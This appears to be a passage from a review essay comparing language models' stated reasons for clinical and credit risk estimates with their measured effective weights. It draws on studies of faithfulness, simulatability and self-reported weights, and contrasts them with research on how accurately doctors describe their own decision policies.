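Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models to estimate the risk of pre-eclampsia severe enough to require delivery before 37 weeks. They started with a low-risk pregnancy and changed one risk factor at a time, which produced 129 synthetic scenarios. They then converted each model's answers to log-odds and fitted a linear model to them, which gave an effective weight for each of 22 predictors. They did the same with the Fetal Medicine Foundation's risk model, a validated calculator that combines a woman's medical history with her blood pressure, blood tests and an ultrasound measurement.

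| Language model | Predictors with the same direction of effect as in the calculator | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82% | 0.59 |
| GPT | 91% | 0.44 |
| Gemini | 73% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 86% | 0.24 |
| Copilot | 77% | 0.22 |
| Mistral | 50% | 0.13 |
| Meta's Llama | 77% | 0.04 |
| Grok | 77% | −0.37 |

R² measures how well a language model's 22 weights match the calculator's in both size and direction. A value of 1 is an exact match, and a negative value is worse than giving every predictor the calculator's average weight. Most of the models were fairly accurate about which predictors raise or lower the risk, but even the best were imprecise about how much. Mistral's 50% is what would be expected by chance. Gemini gave almost no weight to blood pressure, the most influential predictor in the calculator, and Copilot reversed the effects of two blood markers.

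The weights are rough because each model received each scenario only once, so they partly reflect chance variation in its answers. They also apply only to pregnancies close to the low-risk one the team started from. Blood pressure, for example, might carry a different weight in a woman who already has several risk factors.

Cristofor and colleagues recovered effective weights but analysed only the numbers, so they never compared those weights with stated reasons. The comparison would have taken little extra work. If Gemini had cited blood pressure as a main reason for its estimates, its rationales would have failed for the same reason as the invented rationale about creatinine.

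### Stated and measured directions

The closest direct test comes from lending. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open-weight models estimate the probability that borrowers would repay their loans. They calculated SHAP values for these models using 250 loans. This took about 440 requests per loan, whereas measuring a single effective weight takes two requests plus repeats. They also asked each model whether each feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all.

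The study compared the stated and measured effects of two features in detail. For the loan's sub-grade, a fine-grained credit rating, the models' explanations matched their estimates. According to all three models' explanations, a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. But high ratios tended to raise Gemma-2-9B's estimates of the probability of repayment, contradicting its explanation.

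A follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to four models and three tasks: predicting company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. For each numerical feature, the team calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values. They classed the feature's effect as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral in between. They then checked whether the model had given the same label, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

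Averaged over the three tasks, the labels matched for 25% of features with Qwen-2.5-7B and 50% with Gemma-2-9B, and the other two models were in between. When the prompt also asked for a short explanation, the averages rose for all four models, to 29% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Mismatches occurred even among the three features that most influenced a model's estimates.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models judge a feature by its name. Words such as "profit" and "liabilities" have obvious associations, which a model can repeat regardless of how it uses the numbers. Similarly, medical texts link creatinine to kidney injury so often that a model could name it as a reason without having used the patient's result.

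These low match rates probably overstate the problem for clinical rationales. The follow-up used a prompt about a feature's impact "on the classification task", so an answer of "positive" could have meant only that the feature was useful. The models labelled each feature once for the whole task and did not explain their estimates for individual borrowers. They were also weak predictors, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64. SHAP values are estimates, calculated here from only four random orderings of the features, so some mismatches may be measurement errors. Avoiding these errors would require a model trained to use known weights.

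### What the explanations mention

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared what models mention with what affects their answers, using 30 medical exam questions that describe a patient. Another language model listed the facts in each question, such as the symptoms and test results, and rewrote the question with one of them removed. The team collected 50 answers to every version. For each fact they calculated two numbers:

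- its effect, which is zero if the model gives each answer equally often with and without the fact, and grows as the two sets of answers diverge;
- the share of explanations that present the fact as an influence on the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the facts in a question. It is high if explanations often mention the facts that matter and seldom mention the rest.

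The average scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models, since the plausible range for GPT-3.5 (0.18 to 0.77) overlaps heavily with Claude's (0.01 to 0.59). But explanations with scores this low can omit important facts. One question asks about the long-term management of a 19-year-old woman who has collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), yet none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

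Those explanations would have misled a doctor about which facts most affected the model's answers, although every fact they cited was in the question. The score records how strongly a fact affects the answers but not in which direction, so an explanation could describe a harmful factor as protective without scoring lower. It also counts a passing mention of creatinine the same as a statement that creatinine is the main reason. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when facts are correlated.

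### Changing the reasons instead of the patient

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) developed *LAMP*, a method that changes the model's stated reasons but leaves the case as it is. The model first classifies a text, gives a probability and lists its reasons, with an importance weight for each. The researchers alter these weights slightly at random, return them to the model and ask for a new probability. After many rounds, they fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

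The formula fits well if the probability follows the weights closely. In tests on film reviews, hate speech and prompts that only look harmful, the formula accounted for 16% to 42% of the variation in the probabilities, depending on the model and the task. The stated weights therefore had some influence on the answers, but most of the variation came from other sources or wasn't linearly related to the weights.

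A model that receives new importance weights may simply follow them as instructions, so even a perfect fit would not show that the original answer came from the stated reasons. Like deleting steps from written reasoning, the experiment tests only whether the text can influence the answer. Chen and colleagues state that they do not judge faithfulness, but they ran a further check that comes closer to it. A language model rewrote the texts to reflect the altered weights, for example by changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging" in a film review. The formula predicted the probabilities for the rewritten texts better than simple baselines did, so the stated factors had some connection to how the models responded to the content.

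The clinical part of the study measured plausibility by asking three gastroenterologists whether the factors in diagnostic cases pushed each model's probability in the direction the doctors would expect. Their agreement with the models ranged from 0.46 for Mistral Large to 0.70 for GPT-4.1-mini, and their agreement with each other was 0.64.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A rationale that correctly describes how a model assesses patients should help a reader predict the model's answer for a similar patient. Mayne and colleagues used this idea to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

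In the clinical part, a model reads a short description of a patient, answers yes or no and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. Five other language models, the predictors, see both patients and the original answer, and predict the model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Using a second patient from the dataset avoids the impossible combinations of features that single edits can create. But when two features differ, nobody can tell which of them changed the answer.

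The improvement in the predictors' accuracy is the simulatability gain. Predictors who are already right 95% of the time can improve by at most five points, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, it eliminates 30% of the errors (0.06 out of a possible 0.20), for a score of 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

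The test used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three were clinical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence), and the other four covered income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every model's explanations helped on average. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, and was 35% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the models, the gain was highest on the diabetes data, at 43%, and lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6%.

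Some of the remaining error arises because the models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so their answers cannot be predicted perfectly. This limited the achievable gain to about 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading it. In the ten models for which the paper gives figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations met this definition. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the commercial ones. However, some of the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too.

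In the breast cancer data, this happened 1.83 times as often when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. It was no more frequent than usual when their tumours differed in degree of malignancy, the factor that most influenced the models' answers. Radiotherapy may be hard to explain because it lowers the risk of recurrence, but doctors give it to women whose risk is higher. If an explanation only mentions radiotherapy, the reader can't tell which of these the model's estimate reflects.

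### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

An explanation could help the predictors even if it doesn't describe the model that wrote it. If it contains sound medicine that most models follow, it will help predict any of them. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

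| Family | Normalised gain with the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain may therefore come from knowledge that the models share, which a textbook could also supply. So a high gain is weak evidence that a model can report on its own workings.

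Mayne and colleagues reply that the models' own explanations were still better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and that these differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. They infer that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Some of that knowledge could come from the hidden reasoning a model writes before answering, but the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage.

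One example from the staff turnover data shows what this knowledge might look like. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had only recently joined, while Claude's emphasised her low pay for someone of her age and education. For a comparison employee who had been at the company longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not, as their explanations would lead a reader to expect. All five predictors were right about a model's second answer when they read that model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

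The advantage is real but small. The predictors were right about 72% of the time without explanations, so a normalised gain of 1.7 to 4.3 points amounts to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred. However, the comparison can't show that the other 90% or so of the benefit is unrelated to faithfulness. If two models both rely mainly on glucose to diagnose diabetes, an explanation that cites glucose is faithful to both, so swapping one model's explanation for the other's should make no difference.

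The gain also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, individual predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest predictors made fewer of these mistakes even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about five points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Some of the gain might therefore arise because any confident argument for the original answer would discourage predictors from expecting a change.

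That account is incomplete, because Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the opposite tendency. Their predictors tended to expect the model to repeat its original answer, and explanations made them more willing to predict a different one. Explanations improved the predictions of both human participants and language models. Hong and Roth caution that the size of the benefit depends on how researchers construct the altered questions.

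The models were predictable but not good at the clinical tasks. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, they classified only 48% to 61% of the heart disease cases correctly, where guessing would score about 50%. Explanations that models gave with high confidence helped the predictors more than low-confidence ones, but the confident answers were no more likely to be correct. A doctor could therefore learn from such an explanation how the model tends to answer, but would still have no reason to accept its answer.

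The yes-or-no format limits what the test can detect in a risk estimate. Suppose the model in the kidney example outputs "high risk" for any estimate above 30%. A reader who believes that creatinine is the main reason will expect "low risk" once the creatinine is normal. With normal creatinine, the estimate is still 36%, so the output remains "high risk" and the failed prediction shows that the rationale was misleading. If the threshold is 5% instead, the output is "high risk" with or without diabetes and with raised or normal creatinine, so a reader could predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about which factor matters.

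## Can a language model, or a clinician, report its own weights?

Checking what a model reports about its own weights is difficult because the true weights are usually unknown. Researchers can estimate them by editing records, but the estimates are noisy. A match between the reported and estimated weights may also prove little, because a model could have learned from medical textbooks both to respond to creatinine and to name it. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a model to use randomly drawn weights and then asking it to report them.

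### Asking for weights that the researchers chose

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character the team drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

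score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Each a is an attribute, rescaled to a common range, and the w in front of it is its weight. A regression uses the same kind of weighted sum. Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was as likely to be negative, meaning he preferred low ceilings, as positive.

The team trained both models on 50 choices by each character. These 5,000 examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the team fitted a logistic regression to these choices to estimate the weights the models were now using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

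In separate conversations, with no record of their earlier choices, the models stated how heavily they weighted each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. General knowledge of what people like in a condo can't explain this, because the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 when the original models answered the same question without the training. The true correlations may be somewhat higher than 0.5, since 50 choices give only rough estimates of five weights.

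Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights, using the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For preferences the team had not trained into the models, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, the correlation across 100 new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

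The new characters are the closer parallel to medicine, because the model's weights for them came from its general training, as its weight for creatinine normally would. But they are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about cereal could guide both the choice and the report. Both models date from 2024, and the experiment covered only choices between two options with five attributes. It did not test whether similar training would produce accurate reasons for a risk estimate based on a full patient record.

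### What a correlation of 0.5 means for a list of reasons

Suppose a rationale lists five reasons for a patient's high risk of kidney injury, starting with the most important. The correlation between the stated order and the actual order is 0.5 in this invented example:

| Factor | Place in the rationale | Place by actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Raised creatinine | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 2 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 4 |
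| Emergency surgery | 4 | 2 |
| Long anaesthetic | 5 | 5 |

The list puts seven of the ten possible pairs of factors in the right order, compared with the five expected from guessing. If stated and actual weights follow roughly normal distributions, a correlation of 0.5 means that about two pairs in three are in the right order. At 0.75, the correlation after training, just over three in four are.

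But if the creatinine result was a laboratory error, this list would lead a doctor to discard the estimate, although age and emergency surgery both affected it more. The correlation also ignores the overall size of the weights, so a model could score 1 while reporting every weight as twice its true size. And because 0.5 describes all the characters together, some lists will be nearly perfect and others badly wrong, and the doctor can't tell which kind she is reading.

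### Inside a model that reports accurately

A report can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to prefer low ceilings might separately have taught it to state that preference. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared source of the choices and the reports, using the same kind of characters and random weights with the open-weight Qwen3 models.

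In the initial comparison, models of every size learned to choose according to the intended weights, which had correlations of about 0.9 with the weights they used. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the weights it used with any accuracy. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the choices, which the team can't fully explain. Many of the medical experiments on written reasoning used models of about this size.

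Even the largest model learned to choose by the intended weights long before it accurately reported the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, a tuned version's weights in use correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights but at only about 0.25 with its stated weights. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. A hospital that trains a language model on its own patients' outcomes could therefore improve the predictions but, at least for a while, make the explanations worse. Written reasoning may reduce this risk. The model's reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training when it reasoned in text before answering, but the team tried this on only one training run.

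The difference seems to depend on where the model stores what it has learned. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 64 in this case. The team removed the effects of the training from successive layers and found that the accurate version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one. They suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words can use the weights only if they are available early enough. An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. Its reports were inaccurate when training altered all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when training could alter only the first 10, 15 or 20. Restricting the training to later layers didn't help.

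Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately, so testing their choices alone would not have distinguished them. The team estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means the same parts mattered in the same proportions and 0 means the patterns were unrelated, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. The team also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured performance on the other. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

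This is direct evidence that one hidden computation can produce both an answer and a correct account of it. The method can't yet be used to certify a particular model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Within a single model, the similarity for each of 100 characters correlated only weakly (0.20) with the accuracy of the report. Google's Gemma 4 models gave a partly similar result. Strong reporting appeared only in the larger of the two sizes tested, but it did not lag behind the choices.

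### Doctors' stated and measured weights

Psychologists have long tested doctors in much the same way, with a method called policy capturing or judgement analysis. A doctor rates many invented patients whose features vary almost independently of one another. The researcher fits a regression to the ratings, and the regression weights describe how much each feature affected them. The doctor then states how much each feature mattered, and the researcher compares these stated weights with the regression weights. Cristofor and colleagues applied the first half of this method to language models when they recovered effective weights for pre-eclampsia.

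Evans, Harries and colleagues applied the method to 35 general practitioners around Plymouth, England, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995). Each doctor read about 130 invented patients with raised cholesterol, each described by 13 facts, and marked on a scale from 0% to 100% how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards the doctors rated the influence of each fact from 0 to 10 and said whether it had made them more or less likely to prescribe.

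Doctors were right about the main factor. Cholesterol level had the highest stated weight and a statistically significant effect on the ratings of 31 of the 33 doctors with usable data. Doctors were much less reliable about the other factors. Of the 34 interviewed, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a significant effect in that direction for only seven. For signs of hardened arteries, the numbers were 28 and six. Doctors had generally ignored the facts they said they ignored, but they had not always used the facts they said they used.

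The hint experiments found the opposite error in language models, which left out things that had changed their answers. However, the Plymouth interviews could not have revealed an influence missing from the researchers' list of 13. Doctors can also be unaware of influences on their decisions. In *Physicians' tacit and stated policies for determining patient benefit*, Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues (2014) studied referrals to cardiac rehabilitation and found that about one physician in three was unaware of their own bias.

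In a doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), Harries found an average correlation of 0.66 between a doctor's stated and measured weights for the same prescribing task. A formula using the stated weights accounted for 21% of the variation in the ratings, and one using the measured weights accounted for 42%. Part of that gap exists because Harries fitted the measured weights to the same ratings, but in earlier studies reviewed in the thesis, measured weights also did better on new cases. The average correlation between stated and measured weights varied widely across those studies, from 0.20 upwards.

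Prescribing involves more than risk, so doctors might have rated a fact as important because it makes a patient's condition more serious, even if it did not affect their decision. Harries tested this by having 36 general practitioners judge the risk of coronary heart disease itself in 100 invented patients. The average correlation was still only 0.68.

| Factor | Doctors who said it raised their risk judgement | Doctors for whom it had a significant effect |
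|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 36 | 32 |
| Diabetes | 36 | 28 |
| Cholesterol | 36 | 26 |
| Family history | 36 | 20 |
| High blood pressure | 35 | 24 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 33 | 19 |
| Being overweight | 31 | 8 |
| Drinking | 29 | 5 |

Some of the shortfall arises because 100 patients are too few to detect a small weight reliably. But the averages also show a shortfall. Doctors rated being overweight nearly half as important as smoking (3.9 against 8.6 out of 10), while its average weight in their judgements was about an eighth of smoking's (0.05 against 0.39).

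The weights doctors report may be closer to what they look at, or to what they learned should matter, than to what influences their decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes an experiment in which 30 general practitioners chose which facts to see before each decision. Their importance ratings resembled the pattern of what they chose to see, but not of what influenced their decisions. In another experiment, 32 general practitioners tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised their policy no better from the weights they had stated than from those a regression had recovered.

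Harries also found, as Beckstead and colleagues did later, that doctors' stated weights were more alike than their measured ones. This would be expected if the statements came partly from shared teaching. AlMarri and colleagues suspected something similar of language models, which seemed to judge the direction of a financial feature's effect from its name.

The tests behind the doctors' 0.66 and GPT-4o's 0.54 differ too much to show that doctors know their own weights slightly better. Harries calculated a correlation for each doctor and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 weights from 100 kinds of choice. The doctors had just rated the patients and could draw on memory, and they knew from their training that cholesterol would matter. GPT-4o had no record of its choices, and the weights it had to report were random. The best result for people that Plunkett and colleagues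 cite is about 0.80, close to what their models reached after training.

### Should a machine meet a standard that doctors fail?

These results support a common defence of language models. Hospitals rely on doctors' judgement, although doctors describe how they weigh evidence with only moderate accuracy. If a model predicts well and describes its weights about as accurately as a doctor does, rejecting it because its stated reasons are unfaithful seems inconsistent and could deny patients a better estimate. The model's reports may also be easier to improve than a doctor's, since one round of training on correct reports raised the correlation between GPT-4o's reported and actual weights from 0.54 to 0.74.

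Evans and colleagues, by contrast, thought that weighing so many risk factors was too complex for doctors to do by intuition, and recommended clear guidelines, preferably with risk assessment aids. A risk model is such an aid. If its stated reasons are no more reliable than the doctor's own, the model may improve the estimate, but it gives her no better basis for deciding when to override it.

Another reply is that colleagues can question a doctor. This helps if she has examined the patient or knows something that isn't in the record. It is less useful for finding out what influenced her judgement, because a doctor who wrongly believes that family history influenced her will probably repeat that belief when asked. A language model's judgement is easier to examine in this respect. A hospital can send it the same patient record with a different creatinine value as many times as it likes, while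 Evans and colleagues needed 130 invented patients to learn how a single doctor weighed the facts.

Accountability is a stronger reason to demand more of a model's explanation than of a doctor's. A doctor answers to patients, an employer and a regulator for her decisions. She remains answerable when she follows a model's estimate, because the model can't be held accountable, so she needs to know what the estimate depends on.

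Clinicians' errors also spread differently from a language model's. Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, had 28 Irish general practitioners rate 34 versions of one patient with chronic back pain. The patient's motivation accounted for 93% of the total weight in one doctor's judgements of future disability risk, and 1% or less in several others'. Such differences reduce consistency, but they mean that a second opinion can expose a mistake. If many hospitals use the same language model, a second request to it is likely to repeat both the mistake and the misleading reason.

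The comparison with doctors also leaves out the regression. Its stated weights are the ones it uses, so it meets the standard that doctors and language models miss. When the record is a table of measurements, a hospital may lose nothing by insisting on that standard, since the regression that Wang and colleagues tested also predicted better than the language models. The comparison is a stronger defence of language models when the records are written notes and the hospital has no labelled cases on which to train a regression. The hospital's choice might then be between the language model and a doctor's unaided judgement, but it could still measure the model's effective weights rather than rely on its stated reasons.

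## Can a language model explain a trained model's prediction instead?

A hospital can use a trained model to estimate the risk and a language model to describe how much each input contributed to the estimate. The description is faithful if it matches what the trained model did, and anyone who has the contributions can check it against them line by line.

### From a prediction to a paragraph

In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind using data from 42,464 emergency visits by patients with mental health conditions at a hospital in the southern United States. It estimates a patient's risk of returning to the emergency department within 30 days, which happened after 27% of visits.

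An XGBoost model calculates the risk from the patient's record. Software then computes the SHAP values and puts them, in order of size, into a prompt with the patient's record, averages for all patients, and the cut-offs between low and high risk. A language model turns the prompt into a paragraph. For a patient with four visits in the past two months, the paragraph might give the average as 1.03 and state that these visits contributed most to the high estimate. The same design would work for a regression, with the regression's own contributions in place of the SHAP values.

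The last step is to check the text against its inputs. A medical student and a graduate student independently compared 100 of the explanations with the patients' records, the averages and the SHAP values. They found one error, a 92 that should have been 93, which is a good result. Both students gave 99 out of 100 on each of four criteria, including logical coherence and consistency with medical knowledge. One wrong digit shouldn't make a text incoherent, so the students probably gave each explanation a single overall verdict instead of judging the four criteria separately.

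Even an exact translation repeats any errors in the table it translates. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, used the same design to predict poor pain control after abdominal surgery. They estimated each feature's contribution by scrambling that feature and recording how much the prediction changed. Like leave-one-covariate-out, this method can make two early pain scores look unimportant if they carry much the same information, and an exact translation would pass that error on to the doctor.

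### Translating a ranking and guessing one

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can relay a feature ranking they are given and, separately, whether they can work one out themselves. They trained a ridge-penalised logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 loans with 24 features, then ranked the features for each of 500 borrowers by their contributions or SHAP values.

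When the prompt contained the ranking, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, a feature name that read "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years". But the prompt included an instruction to copy the list exactly, and the output contained only feature names, so the test doesn't show whether the models can write accurate prose about a ranking.

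In the other test, the models received the borrower's data and the predicted risk of default, but no ranking of the features, and had to name the four that contributed most. The table shows the share of the true top four that they named, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
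|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would score 17% on average. Without examples, Claude and Gemini therefore did worse than chance at explaining the regression, the simpler of the two models. They probably named factors that usually matter in lending, while this regression relied on others. Geng and colleagues may have made the task harder by calculating each contribution as the weight times the feature's value, which measures it relative to zero rather than to an average borrower. Unless they rescaled the features first, a credit score of around 700 could make a large contribution for nearly everyone, and a language model could hardly guess that from one borrower's data.

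Examples helped more with the regression than with XGBoost. A regression applies the same weights to every borrower, so two examples reveal much of its pattern, whereas XGBoost can use a feature differently for different borrowers.

A small study of intensive care gave a similar result. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, trained XGBoost on 2,353 intensive-care stays to predict death in hospital. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for a ridge regression. They then gave Llama 3.2 3B, a very small language model, the patient's data and XGBoost's estimate, but no SHAP values, and asked it to explain the estimate. For the 14 patients with SHAP values to compare, they measured the overlap between the factors in the explanation and XGBoost's top three, dividing the number of factors in both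 lists by the number in either. The average was 0.17, slightly below the 0.20 that two lists of three would score with one factor in common.

The team also tried a four-step pipeline in which the same language model interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, weighed possible diagnoses and wrote the explanation. The score for use of guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, but the explanations' overlap with XGBoost's main factors fell to 0.08. These numbers are only a rough guide because the test used 14 patients and such a small language model. The language model also saw a cleaned version of the data in which the lactate result, one of XGBoost's most influential features, was missing for 82% of patients.

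Letting the language model experiment on the trained model doesn't solve the problem either, at least for GPT-4o. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain a classifier that predicts whether published medical studies used rigorous methods. GPT-4o hid the words or word fragments in a text one at a time, then hid combinations of its own choosing over ten rounds, to see how the classifier's output changed. It then gave every fragment an importance score.

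The team tested these scores on 200 studies by removing the highest-ranked fragments and measuring the effect on the classifier. The average effect was 0.22 for SHAP, 0.23 for integrated gradients (another standard attribution method) and only about 0.03 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed to turn hundreds of measurements into a consistent set of numbers, even though it had the results of all its experiments in the prompt. Ordinary software is better suited to that task, so it makes more sense for software to calculate the contributions and for the language model only to describe them.

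### What happens to contributions in prose

Describing SHAP values in prose is harder than copying a list of them, because the description must include the direction of each effect and a reason for it. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how well five language models do this. They used the records of 400 people whom trained models had marked for an unfavourable decision, such as refusing a loan or assigning a student to remedial classes. Each language model received a person's record and the three largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. Another language model then extracted the claims for comparison with the inputs.

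| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the wrong directions, a feature that had counted in the person's favour was given as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models made this error with more than half of all favourable features, and Claude made it with 3%. In the data on staff turnover, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o-mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

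Such errors would be especially harmful in medicine, because they would hide the contributions that doctors most need to see. If a language model had explained the 1990s pneumonia model by saying that asthma raised the predicted risk, the explanation would have sounded sensible but hidden the negative weight on asthma.

Low decision thresholds make the problem worse. The team marked students for remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%, so many of them were likely to pass. For a third of these students, the three features with the largest SHAP values all lowered the predicted risk. The two Mistral models sometimes gave a false reason for these students, such as "challenges in the past" when a student had never failed a class. Clinical thresholds can be just as low, such as the 10% used for ovarian tumours, so a patient can be above the threshold even if most of her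 results are reassuring.

A text can also mislead by leaving out contributions that lower the risk. Suppose a regression starts from a log-odds of −3.0. A patient's three largest contributions are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and four smaller ones add up to −1.9. The estimate is 9%, but a text that covers only the top three gives reasons for an estimate of 40%. The share of the total weight that a text covers is therefore worth measuring. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, the factors mentioned in the text accounted for 94% of the total SHAP weight on average over 30 runs. The texts therefore left out little of the weight on average, but they could still misstate whether a factor raised or lowered the risk.

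A sentence can match the table and still mislead. In the emergency-return system, XGBoost's most influential features included entries of "unclear" for exercise and home environment, which applied to 60% and 69% of visits. Ahmed and colleagues caution that these entries probably reflect gaps in the paperwork and not anything about the patient. A sentence such as "her unclear home situation puts her at risk" would agree with the SHAP value but present missing paperwork as a cause of risk. Language models also add causes that the table doesn't contain. GPT-4o-mini told students in poor health that this could affect their ability to focus, although the prompt stated that the trained model had not used their health.

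Invented thresholds could go undetected in the same way. A regression with a single weight for creatinine has no creatinine level at which the predicted risk jumps. A text that described a creatinine as "above the danger level of 110" could still have the right feature, value, direction and rank, so the measures that Van den Bulck and colleagues used would not detect the error.

### Checking the text

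Software can do much of the checking because the contributions are available. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a loop in which a second language model reads the text and extracts each feature's rank, direction and value. The loop then compares these with the SHAP table and gives the model that wrote the text a list of mismatches to correct.

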